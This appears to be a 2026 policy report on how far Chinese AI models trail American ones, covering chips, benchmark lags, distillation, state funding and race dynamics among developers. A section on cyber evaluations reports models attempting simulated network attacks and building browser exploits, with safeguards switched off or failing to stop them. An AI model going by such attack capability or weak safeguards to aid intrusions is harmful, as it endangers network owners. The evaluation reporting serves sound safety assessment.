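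Chinese labs appear to be limited at least partly by chips. Tencent had reportedly agreed to rent 100,000 chips from Oracle for five years, but Oracle cancelled the lease in early November. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that research had repeatedly slowed in the past year, partly because they lacked compute. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers soon after releasing Kimi K3 in July.

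Chinese engineers probably learned useful techniques from working with scarce chips, but efficiency makes up for only part of the missing hardware. A laboratory that needs half as much compute for the same result, but has a fifth as many chips as its rival, can do only two-fifths as much. DeepSeek also publishes many of its methods, so American developers can use them on larger clusters.

### What more money can buy

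Until November 2026, Chinese labs could buy a good deal of computing power abroad. According to ChinaTalk's count of Epoch AI's data, sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100 equivalents from January to October. If the new rule works, most further spending will have to go to chips inside China, where supply responds slowly to extra money.

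Part of that spending only moves chips from one Chinese company to another. When DeepSeek outbids a smaller lab for a thousand servers, it gets a better model, but China has no more chips than before. Higher prices do attract more smugglers, but the chips they bring in are expensive. DeepSeek enlarged its second round partly because chip prices had risen, and at this autumn's prices in China the full sum would buy about 44,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. A buyer outside China could get about 211,000 for the same money, assuming a server with eight of them costs 4 million yuan, which is a guess somewhat above the average import value in the trade data.

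Even Alibaba, which has plenty of cash, may cut its long-term plans because the rules on compute are changing. Eddie Wu expects its cloud revenue to grow by 30% to 45% next year, compared with 53% in the latest quarter. Alibaba's negative free cash flow also gave Wu a reason to cut spending, and investors may accept a cut more readily if he can blame export controls. He still expects spending to peak in 2027 and early 2028, so he was not announcing a retreat.

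Chinese labs can still spend money on things that Washington does not restrict. Some of Alibaba's recent spending went on ordinary processors, which AI agents need to run software and search the web. Labs can also hire researchers, pay for better training data and adapt their software to Huawei's chips. This spending can noticeably improve a model, but it helps less when engineers have to wait for compute to test their ideas. Investment in chip factories could eventually end the shortage, but new production lines take years to build and need equipment that US export controls also cover.

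If Washington and Beijing both lifted their chip restrictions, Chinese companies would soon be limited by their budgets. At $30,000 each, the 1.12 million H200s that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for would cost about 235 billion yuan, more than Alibaba's likely capital spending in 2026. The bureau returned the applications without a decision. Companies facing a shortage often ask for more than they expect to receive, but the two were prepared to seek permission for purchases on that scale. The four largest American companies would still spend at least five times as much as their Chinese counterparts, so freely available chips would narrow the gap in compute but not close it.

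## How far behind the frontier are Chinese models?

Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models between two and ten months behind the best American models that the public can use. Much of that range comes from the choice of tests. Estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro alone range from two to eight months.

### Turning scores into months

Testers measure the lag by taking a Chinese model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, and finding the first American model that scored at least as high. The lag is the time between the two models' releases. The same method works for an index, which combines several benchmarks into one score.

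Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. It scores 337 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier, on 1 September, so Kimi was about two months behind at release. No other open-weight model had beaten Kimi's score by 3 December, and the passage of time alone had lengthened the lag to 93 days, or about three months. Anthropic had meanwhile released Fable 5.2, which scores 368.

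The result depends on which date counts as the release. Moonshot let customers use K3.1 Pro on its own servers from 23 October, as Willison (2026) noted that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Counting from then, Kimi was 52 days behind.

The size of the gap also depends on the index. Willison reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, two points above Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. Raschka used a separate index because the main one changes its tests from version to version, so its scores can't be used to compare models across years. On the index Raschka used, Fable 5.1 does at least as well as Kimi.

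A small difference in score can change a model's estimated lag by months. In the data behind Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, with 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025. If Kimi had scored 1.7 points lower, its lag would have been measured from GPT-5 instead, at more than eight months. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so the data are consistent with either lag. Averages over several models are more reliable, and Epoch's average lag for the best open-weight models since January 2026 is four months.

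### Why testers disagree about DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models released about two months before it. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the independent tracker yaroslavvb, finds a similar lag, 2.2 months, using Artificial Analysis's main index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested V4 Pro and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

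CAISI uses a method from exam scoring that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task from the record of which models solved which tasks. It assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two. Each 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

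The results differ greatly from one test to another:

| Test, % of tasks solved | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths contest (SMT 2025) | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Rewriting programs in another language, not public (PortBench) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
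| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32 | 46 | 71 |

The maths and science tests are now too easy to separate the best models. V4 Pro also does much worse on the two tests that CAISI kept from developers, as one would expect if developers train on material resembling the public tests. But that can't fully explain this, because V4 Pro did worst on hacking challenges drawn from an existing training platform. It also seems weaker at long tasks with many steps.

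CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls, so it is not neutral. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and a separate analysis found the same pattern. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and estimated that open models lag by 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones.

SPAR (2026), a research project, found that companies' published scores for their own models run about five percentage points above independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. The private tests are probably a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work. That would put the best Chinese models of spring 2026 closer to eight months behind the frontier than two.

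### Strong at web pages, weaker at hacking

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, came close to the best American models on Artificial Analysis's main index. It scored 57, against 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. Fable 5 had been out for 37 days and GPT-5.6 Sol for a week, so some people concluded that China had caught up.

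The results for particular skills vary much more. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 was the first Chinese model to top a ranking in which people judge web pages built by models. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, K3 solved about 39%, while some American models solved close to 90%. Raschka puts K3 95 days behind when its parameters were released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months, with a minimum of four, because he expected K3 to do worse in practice than on benchmarks.

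Cybersecurity is one of the Chinese models' weaker areas. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute and the American centre had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, and the two best American models in six and seven. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so the gap may be smaller in practice for a criminal.

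Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index in October 2026, with a score that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). It is still capable enough to do damage. In a controlled test, it built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

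Britain's institute arrived at four to seven months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2, in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The ranges overlap, and the main 2026 estimates line up as follows:

| Tester | Date | Model | Tests | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Mid-2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General index | 2.2 |
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 3 |
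| Epoch AI | May | Best open-weight models | General index | 4 |
| UK AISI | July | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Barry | October | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, some tests not public | 8 |

### How the gap has moved since 2023

In February 2024, more than a dozen engineers and industry insiders estimated that China was at least a year behind in generative AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's rush to dominate AI comes with a twist*. One investor said two to three years. Epoch AI, measuring over a longer period, found a smaller gap. Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model that led Epoch's index in that time was American.

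The gap shrank most within a few weeks. DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, was nearly ten months behind by yaroslavvb's count. R1, released the next month, was 130 days behind by Raschka's. R1 was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced the first such model only the previous September. DeepSeek closed more than half the gap by adopting this method early, which took much less compute than training a far larger model.

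Progress since then is harder to judge. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was at its smallest around R1's release. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. In cybersecurity, the British institute found that the lag shrank from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. Raschka's figures also fall, from 130 days for R1 to 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro, but they measure the lag on release day, when a strong new model has just cut it to its lowest. The estimates suggest that Chinese developers closed most of the gap by early 2025 and that it has stayed roughly the same since.

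A trend line from 2023 to 2026 is hard to interpret because it joins results from different tests. Testers have to replace a benchmark once models get nearly everything right on it. The leading open-weight models were also not always Chinese. Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind the frontier in 2024, but Meta is American, so that figure doesn't measure China's gap. The open-weight gap is a better guide to China's now that Chinese companies make the best open models. The leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

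### What the months leave out

All these lags compare models the public can use, and American laboratories have stronger ones that they have not released. Chinese laboratories also finish models before they publish them, so the measured gap is off by the difference between the two delays. If American companies wait four months on average and Chinese companies wait one, the true gap is three months longer than the measured one. Nobody outside the companies knows either delay.

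Estimates for open-weight models also omit closed Chinese models, such as ByteDance's and some of Alibaba's. This made little difference on Epoch's index in April 2026, when Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2, slightly below the open Kimi K2.6, released the same day. The omission could matter more now that Alibaba keeps its latest flagship closed.

A month of lag also means more when models improve faster. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, counted in human working time. On that measure, the Mozilla foundation put open models about 4.4 months behind the best closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla estimated that the best closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours, and that this length was doubling every 5.5 months.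 A lag of 4.4 months would put open models at roughly five to seven hours.

Mozilla also calculated that open models double their task length every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. However, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and the other measures don't show the gap closing this way. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 estimates that task lengths double about every four months. At that rate, a model eight months behind would manage tasks only a quarter as long as a frontier model's.

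Few people who download a leading Chinese model can run it well. Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 AI chips. The best open model that fits on one server scores about ten points below the top model on the main Artificial Analysis index, a larger gap than the headline lag suggests.

### The distillation dispute

Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier with far less compute. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the operations OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi scored only two points lower than GPT-5 half a year later. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and US government agencies all accused Chinese companies of making up the difference in compute partly by distilling American models.

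Developers everywhere use distillation, often on their own models, and it is not illegal. The dispute is about consent and scale. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. In September, US authorities accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Commerce Department officials had already warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July that some of this distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against theft but made no firm promise, according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026).

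Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make small, cheap models for factories, including in its January 2026 plan for AI in manufacturing. The documents do not tell companies to distil American models. Some Chinese developers have asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

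A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its answer, since Washington wants to show that China's progress depends on American work and the developers want credit for their own.

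The public evidence fits the second view somewhat better. Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot clearly distilled Claude, but he calls distillation "nothing close to the whole story" of Kimi K3. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model, and he thinks its size explains many of its gains. R1's sudden advance in January 2025 came from a training method that DeepSeek developed and published. Distillation does help explain why Chinese models stay months behind the leaders without passing them, since a developer cannot learn from an American model before it is available. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave Chinese developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

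Prominent US developers, in turn, now build products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). They have permission, because the Chinese developers published the parameters for others to use.

The Chinese data-security investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot could show how much distillation helps them keep up, if it has made the two companies distil less. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out too soon afterwards to show much, because Moonshot had probably collected most of its training data before the investigation. DeepSeek's V5 should reveal more, but if it falls further behind the frontier, the switch to Huawei's chips could also be the cause.

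## Did state money cause the progress?

Chinese developers had closed most of the gap with the American leaders by January 2025, the month the government set up its national AI fund, so the fund can't have caused the catch-up. Older state spending might have. It could have paid for the models themselves or for the chips, power and skilled people they require. It could also have steered companies towards work they would not otherwise have chosen.

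### Who had paid when the models succeeded

Private money paid for most of the best-known Chinese models before any state investor bought in. The state has been involved for much longer in the industries that supply them.

| Model or input | Who paid for the early work | When state money came |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | High-Flyer, the founder's hedge fund | June 2026, 17 months later |
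| Alibaba's Qwen | Alibaba, from its other businesses | No known state stake |
| Moonshot's Kimi | Alibaba, Tencent and venture funds | 2026, at a valuation of 245 billion yuan |
| Zhipu's GLM | Tsinghua University, then Alibaba, Ant and Tencent | By December 2024, before its strongest models |
| Chip factories such as SMIC's | State funds and the stock market | 2014 at the latest |
| The power grid | State-owned grid companies | From the start |

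Zhipu is the best case for the view that state money caused the progress, because state investors backed it well before it released the GLM-5 models that made it a leader in open-weight AI. But its whole December 2024 round raised 3 billion yuan, and Zhipu raised 13 times as much from its listing and later sales of shares and bonds in 2026.

DeepSeek first received a small amount of state-linked money in June 2026. Much larger sums followed in the second round, which closed at the end of October. The second-round money came too late to affect any model released so far, so any effect will show in the models of 2027.

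### What the state built around the models

The state's clearest contribution is skilled people. Zhipu grew out of a public university, and Hangzhou's model developers draw largely on another, Zhejiang University, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. Liang Wenfeng studied there. The government was also funding AI research before the rush to build chatbots. One estimate puts that spending at up to $10 billion (70 billion yuan) in 2018 alone, but nobody has worked out how much of it went into language models.

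The chip funds have contributed less to the models than their size suggests. SMIC, which the Big Fund backs, makes many of Huawei's AI chips, but Chinese laboratories have trained most of their best models on Nvidia hardware. If DeepSeek trains a strong V5 on Huawei's chips next year, the Big Fund will have a much better claim to some credit.

In 2022 the NDRC launched Eastern Data, Western Computing, a plan to send computing work from the coast to provinces with cheap power. It includes eight computing hubs and ten clusters of data centres. A start-up in Shanghai can train a model on chips rented in Inner Mongolia. Since one training run can't easily span several provinces, the plan helps small developers more than those near the frontier.

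The state has also kept foreign competitors out, at almost no cost to the budget. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) lists protection from Western companies among the factors behind China's internet boom in the 2010s. Chinese chatbots have similar protection, because no American chatbot has a licence to serve the Chinese public. Doubao might have far fewer users if ChatGPT were available in China.

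### Whether good investors want state money

*Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2023) reports an experiment from late 2019 in which 688 Chinese managers of venture and private equity funds each rated 20 invented investors on a scale of one to ten. A computer assembled the profiles at random, so investors with government ties were no richer on average than the others. The managers had a reason to answer honestly, because Zero2IPO, the data company that ran the survey, promised to introduce them to real investors like those they rated highly.

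Government ties lowered an investor's rating by 0.114 points, against an average of 6.4. The effect is small, but the researchers calculate that the average manager would give up nearly $70 million (490 million yuan) of potential investment to avoid them. Links to the central government lowered the rating by 0.327 points, while links to a local government had no measurable effect, perhaps because local officials can speed up permits and grant tax breaks. The best-performing private managers disliked government investors most, and in a follow-up survey managers complained mainly of political interference in their decisions.

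This experiment is good evidence of what fund managers preferred when they still had a choice. By 2024 state capital supplied 82% of new money from limited partners, and a manager who refused it might have been unable to raise a fund. The experiment also concerned investors in funds, so it applies to model developers only by analogy. DeepSeek's terms fit the result well. The company had more bidders than it would accept, and it took the phone companies' money without giving them votes.

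### Subsidies and productivity

Since 2007, Chinese law has required listed companies to disclose their direct subsidies. In *Picking Winners?* (2022), Branstetter, Li and Ren found that the total rose from 28 billion yuan in 2007 to 203 billion in 2018. They used BERT, an early Google language model, to sort the payments by purpose, and estimated each company's productivity, meaning how much it produced from its workers and capital.

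Stanford SCCEI's *Do Government Subsidies Promote Productivity Growth in China?* reports that less productive companies received more subsidies, and that their productivity then grew more slowly than that of other companies. Even subsidies for research or new equipment brought no visible improvement in productivity. Employment rose in the year of the payment but later fell, possibly because companies had inflated their staff numbers to qualify.

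Officials may have been helping companies that were already in trouble, and the researchers call their analysis largely descriptive. The sample probably also leaves out the companies that have paid for most of Chinese AI, since Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are listed in Hong Kong or New York and ByteDance is unlisted. The government's methods have also changed. A RAND report on industrial policy under Xi describes a system that has become more centralised, relies more on finance and has closer ties to national security.

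Branstetter and colleagues also describe two sets of studies of Innofund, a Chinese programme for small technology companies, that reached different results with different methods. Researchers who matched grant winners with similar companies found that the winners later patented and exported more. Another team used the programme's internal records to compare applicants on either side of the cut-off for a grant, and found no effect on survival, patents or venture funding. The matched winners may have done better because officials picked companies that would have done well anyway, for reasons that matching could not detect.

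### Government funds in AI companies

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of state investment in AI. It traces money from 1,863 government funds through up to four layers of other funds, and finds that 9,623 AI companies received $184 billion (about 1.3 trillion yuan) between 2000 and 2023. AI made up 23% of the government funds' investment and 21% of the private funds', so government funds favored AI only slightly more than private funds did.

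Beraja and colleagues defined AI companies very broadly. They searched business registrations for words such as "robotics", "automation" and "big data", and found 1.4 million companies. The 1.3 trillion yuan therefore includes a lot of money for factory equipment and ordinary software.

When the government funds invested, the companies they chose had produced about a third as much software as those that private funds chose. Afterwards the state-backed companies' output grew by around 500%, faster than that of the privately backed ones. But a company that starts small can grow by a larger percentage and still fall further behind. If one company goes from two programs to 12, it has grown by 500%, while another that goes from six to 30 has grown by 400% and increased its lead from four programs to 18. The privately backed companies stayed ahead in total output.

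It is also unclear why the state-backed companies were weaker at the start. Government funds may look for overlooked companies, especially in poorer provinces where private investors are scarce. The strongest companies may also turn the state down, as Colonnelli and colleagues' results suggest. Beraja and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations because they observe only the deals that both sides accepted.

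Among companies with both government and private investors, the government invested first in 71% of cases. Private funds were much more likely to follow when a government fund had invested in the company directly than when the money had passed through another fund. Private investors seem to treat a direct state investment as a sign of official approval. But the state bought into DeepSeek and Moonshot after private investors had made them valuable. Beraja and colleagues say more evidence is needed on whether the innovation was worth the cost.

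Two more recent studies reach different conclusions about innovation. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) examines a 2014 change to the budget law that made it harder for cities to hand out subsidies. The cities that had relied most on subsidies turned to venture funds instead. They then had fewer new companies than other cities, but those companies had more registered capital, and the cities gained more patents and private venture money.

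Isabelle Zhang, a doctoral candidate in law at the University of Virginia, used 20 years of data on 280 cities to compare those with and without government venture capital funds. In ECGI's *The Hidden Tradeoff in Public Venture Capital*, she reports that the funds increased early-stage investment but reduced the number of new companies. She also reports that invention patents, which examiners review in substance, fell, while design patents, which need no such review, rose.

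The results may be compatible. Cheng and colleagues measure what happened when funds replaced subsidies, while Isabelle Zhang compares having a fund with not having one. Venture funds could be better than subsidies and still worse than leaving companies alone. Neither study separates language models from other industries, and patents would be a poor measure of progress in language models because many Chinese laboratories publish their best work as papers and openly released model parameters.

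No study has yet measured how state money affects the quality of a language model, and the usual methods may never be able to. China has perhaps ten serious developers, and all five leading start-ups have now taken state-linked money, so there are too few similar companies without it to compare them with.

### Whether the money steers companies

The evidence for state steering is stronger in ordinary industry than in model development. Isabelle Zhang found that government funds raised the number of new companies in favoured sectors and lowered it in others. Private investors told her that they followed the cities' priorities to get further funding, faster approvals and easier listings.

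*Governmental Venture Capital and Startup AI Innovation* looks at start-ups outside the core AI industry between 2010 and 2019. Government-backed start-ups filed more AI patents than privately backed ones, though the difference was smaller in regions with more corruption. The result bears directly on AI Plus, which is meant to encourage companies such as machine-parts makers to add AI to their products. However, the study used matching, as did the more favorable Innofund studies.

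Cheng and Lim (2025) argue in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* that local governments use financial support to align AI companies with the central government's aims. Beijing's city government, for example, offers compute vouchers that refund 40% of the cost of computing on Chinese chips and 30% on foreign ones, according to American Affairs. The same work can therefore cost nearly 17% more on Chinese chips before the refund without the customer paying more. That might sway a small company, but probably not one whose engineers would have to rewrite their software.

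Hangzhou pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source, and 5 million yuan for products used in manufacturing and heavy industry. One million yuan would buy about five of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the payment can't have been the reason DeepSeek and Alibaba, both based in the city, published their models.

### The case that much of it was waste

Wang reports that investors who see a bubble cite the disappearance of some 80,000 AI companies from China's business register within two years. That figure must rest on a much broader definition than the industry ministry's, which yields just over 6,600 AI companies, according to Caixin. Beraja and colleagues found 1.4 million companies. Losing 80,000 of those in two years would be about 3% a year, a low closure rate for small companies in most countries. Most of these companies probably never tried to build a model.

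The idle data centres that local governments built to meet official targets are better evidence of waste. China is short of chips, so these centres wasted not only money but also hardware that some laboratory could have used. According to The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?*, critics also cite corruption and waste in the state chip funds that preceded the national AI fund.

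The STAR50, an index of companies on Shanghai's technology board, fell 40% in less than four months, and AI and chip stocks lost about $480 billion (3.4 trillion yuan) in value, according to *China’s AI stock bubble bursts*, a Reuters report published in Mint. The index still trades at around 100 times the past year's earnings, compared with about 30 for America's Nasdaq 100. The robot maker Unitree has lost half its value since it listed in August. Small savers bore much of that loss, while the state's internet fund, which first bought shares in 2022, has probably still made money.

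The model developers look expensive too. Moonshot's last round valued it at about 50 times its recurring revenue. OpenAI's November round valued it at about 25 times, based on figures in Global Times' *As ‘AI bubble’ debate heats up, what’s the impact on China?* Moonshot's very fast growth justifies some of the difference.

*Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) describes similar fears from 2018 that government money was inflating a bubble in Chinese AI and pushing expert private investors into later funding rounds. Funding fell in 2019, but the industry recovered.

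### The bubble as industrial policy

Wang accepts that these may be signs of a coming correction, but thinks they are more likely signs that industrial policy is working. The government pours money into a favoured industry, too many companies enter, most fail, and the survivors are large enough and sell cheaply enough to dominate. She points to solar panels and electric cars as precedents.

Clean technology and electric cars offer precedents. Investment in Chinese clean-technology factories rose from $37 billion (259 billion yuan) in 2018 to $189 billion (1.3 trillion yuan) in 2023, then fell steeply as factories produced more than they could sell, according to the research firm Rhodium Group. More than 400 makers of electric cars have closed since 2018, and some survivors are now turning profitable, Angela Huyue Zhang and S. Alex Yang said on Sinica's *The Platform State*. They call the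 intermediate stage "profitless dominance". Reuters' *China backseat driving risks sending AI off course* says the planning that caused price wars also helped create the car maker BYD.

Local governments cause much of the duplication. Fang, Li and Lu (2025), in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, found that the drawbacks of Chinese industrial policy include industry-wide overcapacity and badly located investment. About 80% of the policies they collected came from local governments and 13% from the centre, according to Stanford FSI's *What Two Decades of Data Reveal About China’s Industrial Policy*. When many cities each want their own champion, the country gets far more companies than it needs. The Asset, a financial magazine, argues that this overbuilding is an advantage in AI.

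Whether the policy was worth its cost is harder to judge. Foreign buyers got much of the benefit of cheap solar panels, while Chinese taxpayers and investors bore much of the cost. Branstetter and colleagues cite research on shipbuilding that found subsidies greatly increased China's output and market share but did little for long-term profits or innovation, and cost more than they were worth.

### Where the comparison with solar fails

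Spreading money across many entrants worked for solar, but it wastes more of the money at the AI frontier. A hundred factories that each make one gigawatt of panels a year together make 100 gigawatts, while a hundred developers with 1,000 chips each can't train the model that one developer could train with 100,000.

The industries also leave different things behind when companies fail. Another manufacturer can buy a bankrupt solar factory and keep making panels. A failed AI developer's model may be out of date within a year, and its chips lose most of their value within about five years. Global Times compares AI with the 19th-century railway boom, which left useful infrastructure after investors had lost their money, but railway tracks last for decades. The engineers and published methods do remain, and other companies can use the methods for free.

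Price wars also affect AI developers differently from solar companies. A solar company on thin margins can keep selling the same panel for years, but an AI developer must keep paying for larger training runs to stay near the frontier. The Week's *Why China's AI bubble is bursting* quotes the Financial Times on the worry that competition may leave Chinese laboratories, which give their models away and charge for computing, with too little revenue to develop stronger models. State investors could cover the shortfall, but paying for training runs year after year costs far more than helping an industry to start.

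Solar manufacturers could also buy equipment freely, so more money soon led to more factories. In AI, export controls limit the supply of chips, so much of any extra money goes to higher chip prices.

The comparison works better for products that use models. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, and distillation makes it fairly cheap to imitate a stronger one a few months later, so many companies can compete to put AI into cars, robots and office software. China already has more than 140 makers of humanoid robots, and robots, like solar panels, get cheaper as factories make more of them.

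Singer doubts that even this will go as smoothly as the spread of mobile payments and food delivery, where the technology already worked and companies mainly needed money to find customers. In September 2025 he expected a shortage of investment to stall most AI Plus projects. Investors have since put far more money into Chinese AI, but his other objection still holds. A hospital needs months or years to fit a model to its records, staff and legal duties, and a cheaper model does little to shorten that work.

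## Does the competition produce the race that safety researchers fear?

A price war among solar companies mostly hurts the companies themselves, but AI developers could also hurt everyone else if the fear of losing leads them to skip time-consuming precautions. Safety researchers call this pressure race dynamics. The rivalry between China and the United States involves some of it, but American companies are much closer to one another in capability than Chinese companies are to the best American ones. The American companies would have strong reasons to hurry even without China.

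### How a race cuts safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

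A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds that outcome. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − D. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − D. If it accepts defeat, the leader's AI works safely with probability s, so the follower's expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking pays when

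s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader therefore chooses s = D/e, the highest level of safety that does not tempt the follower to overtake. If D is at least e, the leader can choose s = 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

| Lead D | Enmity e | Leader's safety s | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
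| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

Doubling the lead in the first row has the same effect as halving the enmity. In the last row, the follower would have to give up so much safety to win that it would rather lose, which lets the leader take every precaution.

Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the follower's, because the leader would rather win than lose even if it barely dislikes the other side. If an American company leads, the precautions it takes therefore depend on how badly the rival behind it wants to avoid losing.

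If the leader has several rivals with different enmities, it has to deter each of them, so its safety cannot exceed the smallest value of D/e among them. Suppose the closest American rival is three months behind, the closest Chinese rival is nine months behind, and a month's lead counts the same against both. The Chinese rival then limits the leader's safety only if its enmity is more than three times the American rival's.

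The race model leaves out a great deal. It has a single finishing line, and only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas hackers have already misused language models that trail the frontier by months. Each team's capability is fixed, so none can catch up by copying. There are no regulators or agreements, and money matters only as part of a team's capability. In the model, safety work always slows a team down, but some real safety work, such as training a language model to follow instructions, also makes a better product. The percentages illustrate the incentives and are not forecasts.

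D uses the same scale as safety, so converting a lead in months to D requires an assumption about how much longer it would take to build the AI with complete precautions than with none. If complete precautions add 24 months, and each month adds the same amount of safety, a six-month lead is a D of 0.25. If they add eight months, it is 0.75. Nobody has measured how much time they would actually add.

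### What Chinese investment changes

Chinese money could affect the size of the lead, the number of teams, how much they value winning, how hostile they are to each other, and what they know about each other.

The best evidence on the American lead comes from estimates of how much Chinese labs gain by following American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American work. The longer figure rests on a calculation by the Institute for Progress that leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. Distillation closes about half of that gap.

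A 16-fold advantage in compute is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for a little over three months of the American lead. If Chinese labs doubled their compute while American labs added none, the lead would shrink by about that much. But the four largest American companies are spending at least five times as much as their Chinese counterparts, and export controls make it hard for Chinese labs to buy chips even when they have the money. The measured gap has stayed roughly the same since early 2025, which suggests that most Chinese spending since then has only kept it from growing.

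ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting" to "distillation", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind someone else. Chinese labs also buy training data more cheaply once American labs have paid the high initial price, and they read about methods that others have already shown to work. A lab that relies on drafting can stay close to the leader but cannot easily pass it just by dropping its precautions, which makes the real follower less threatening than the one in the model.

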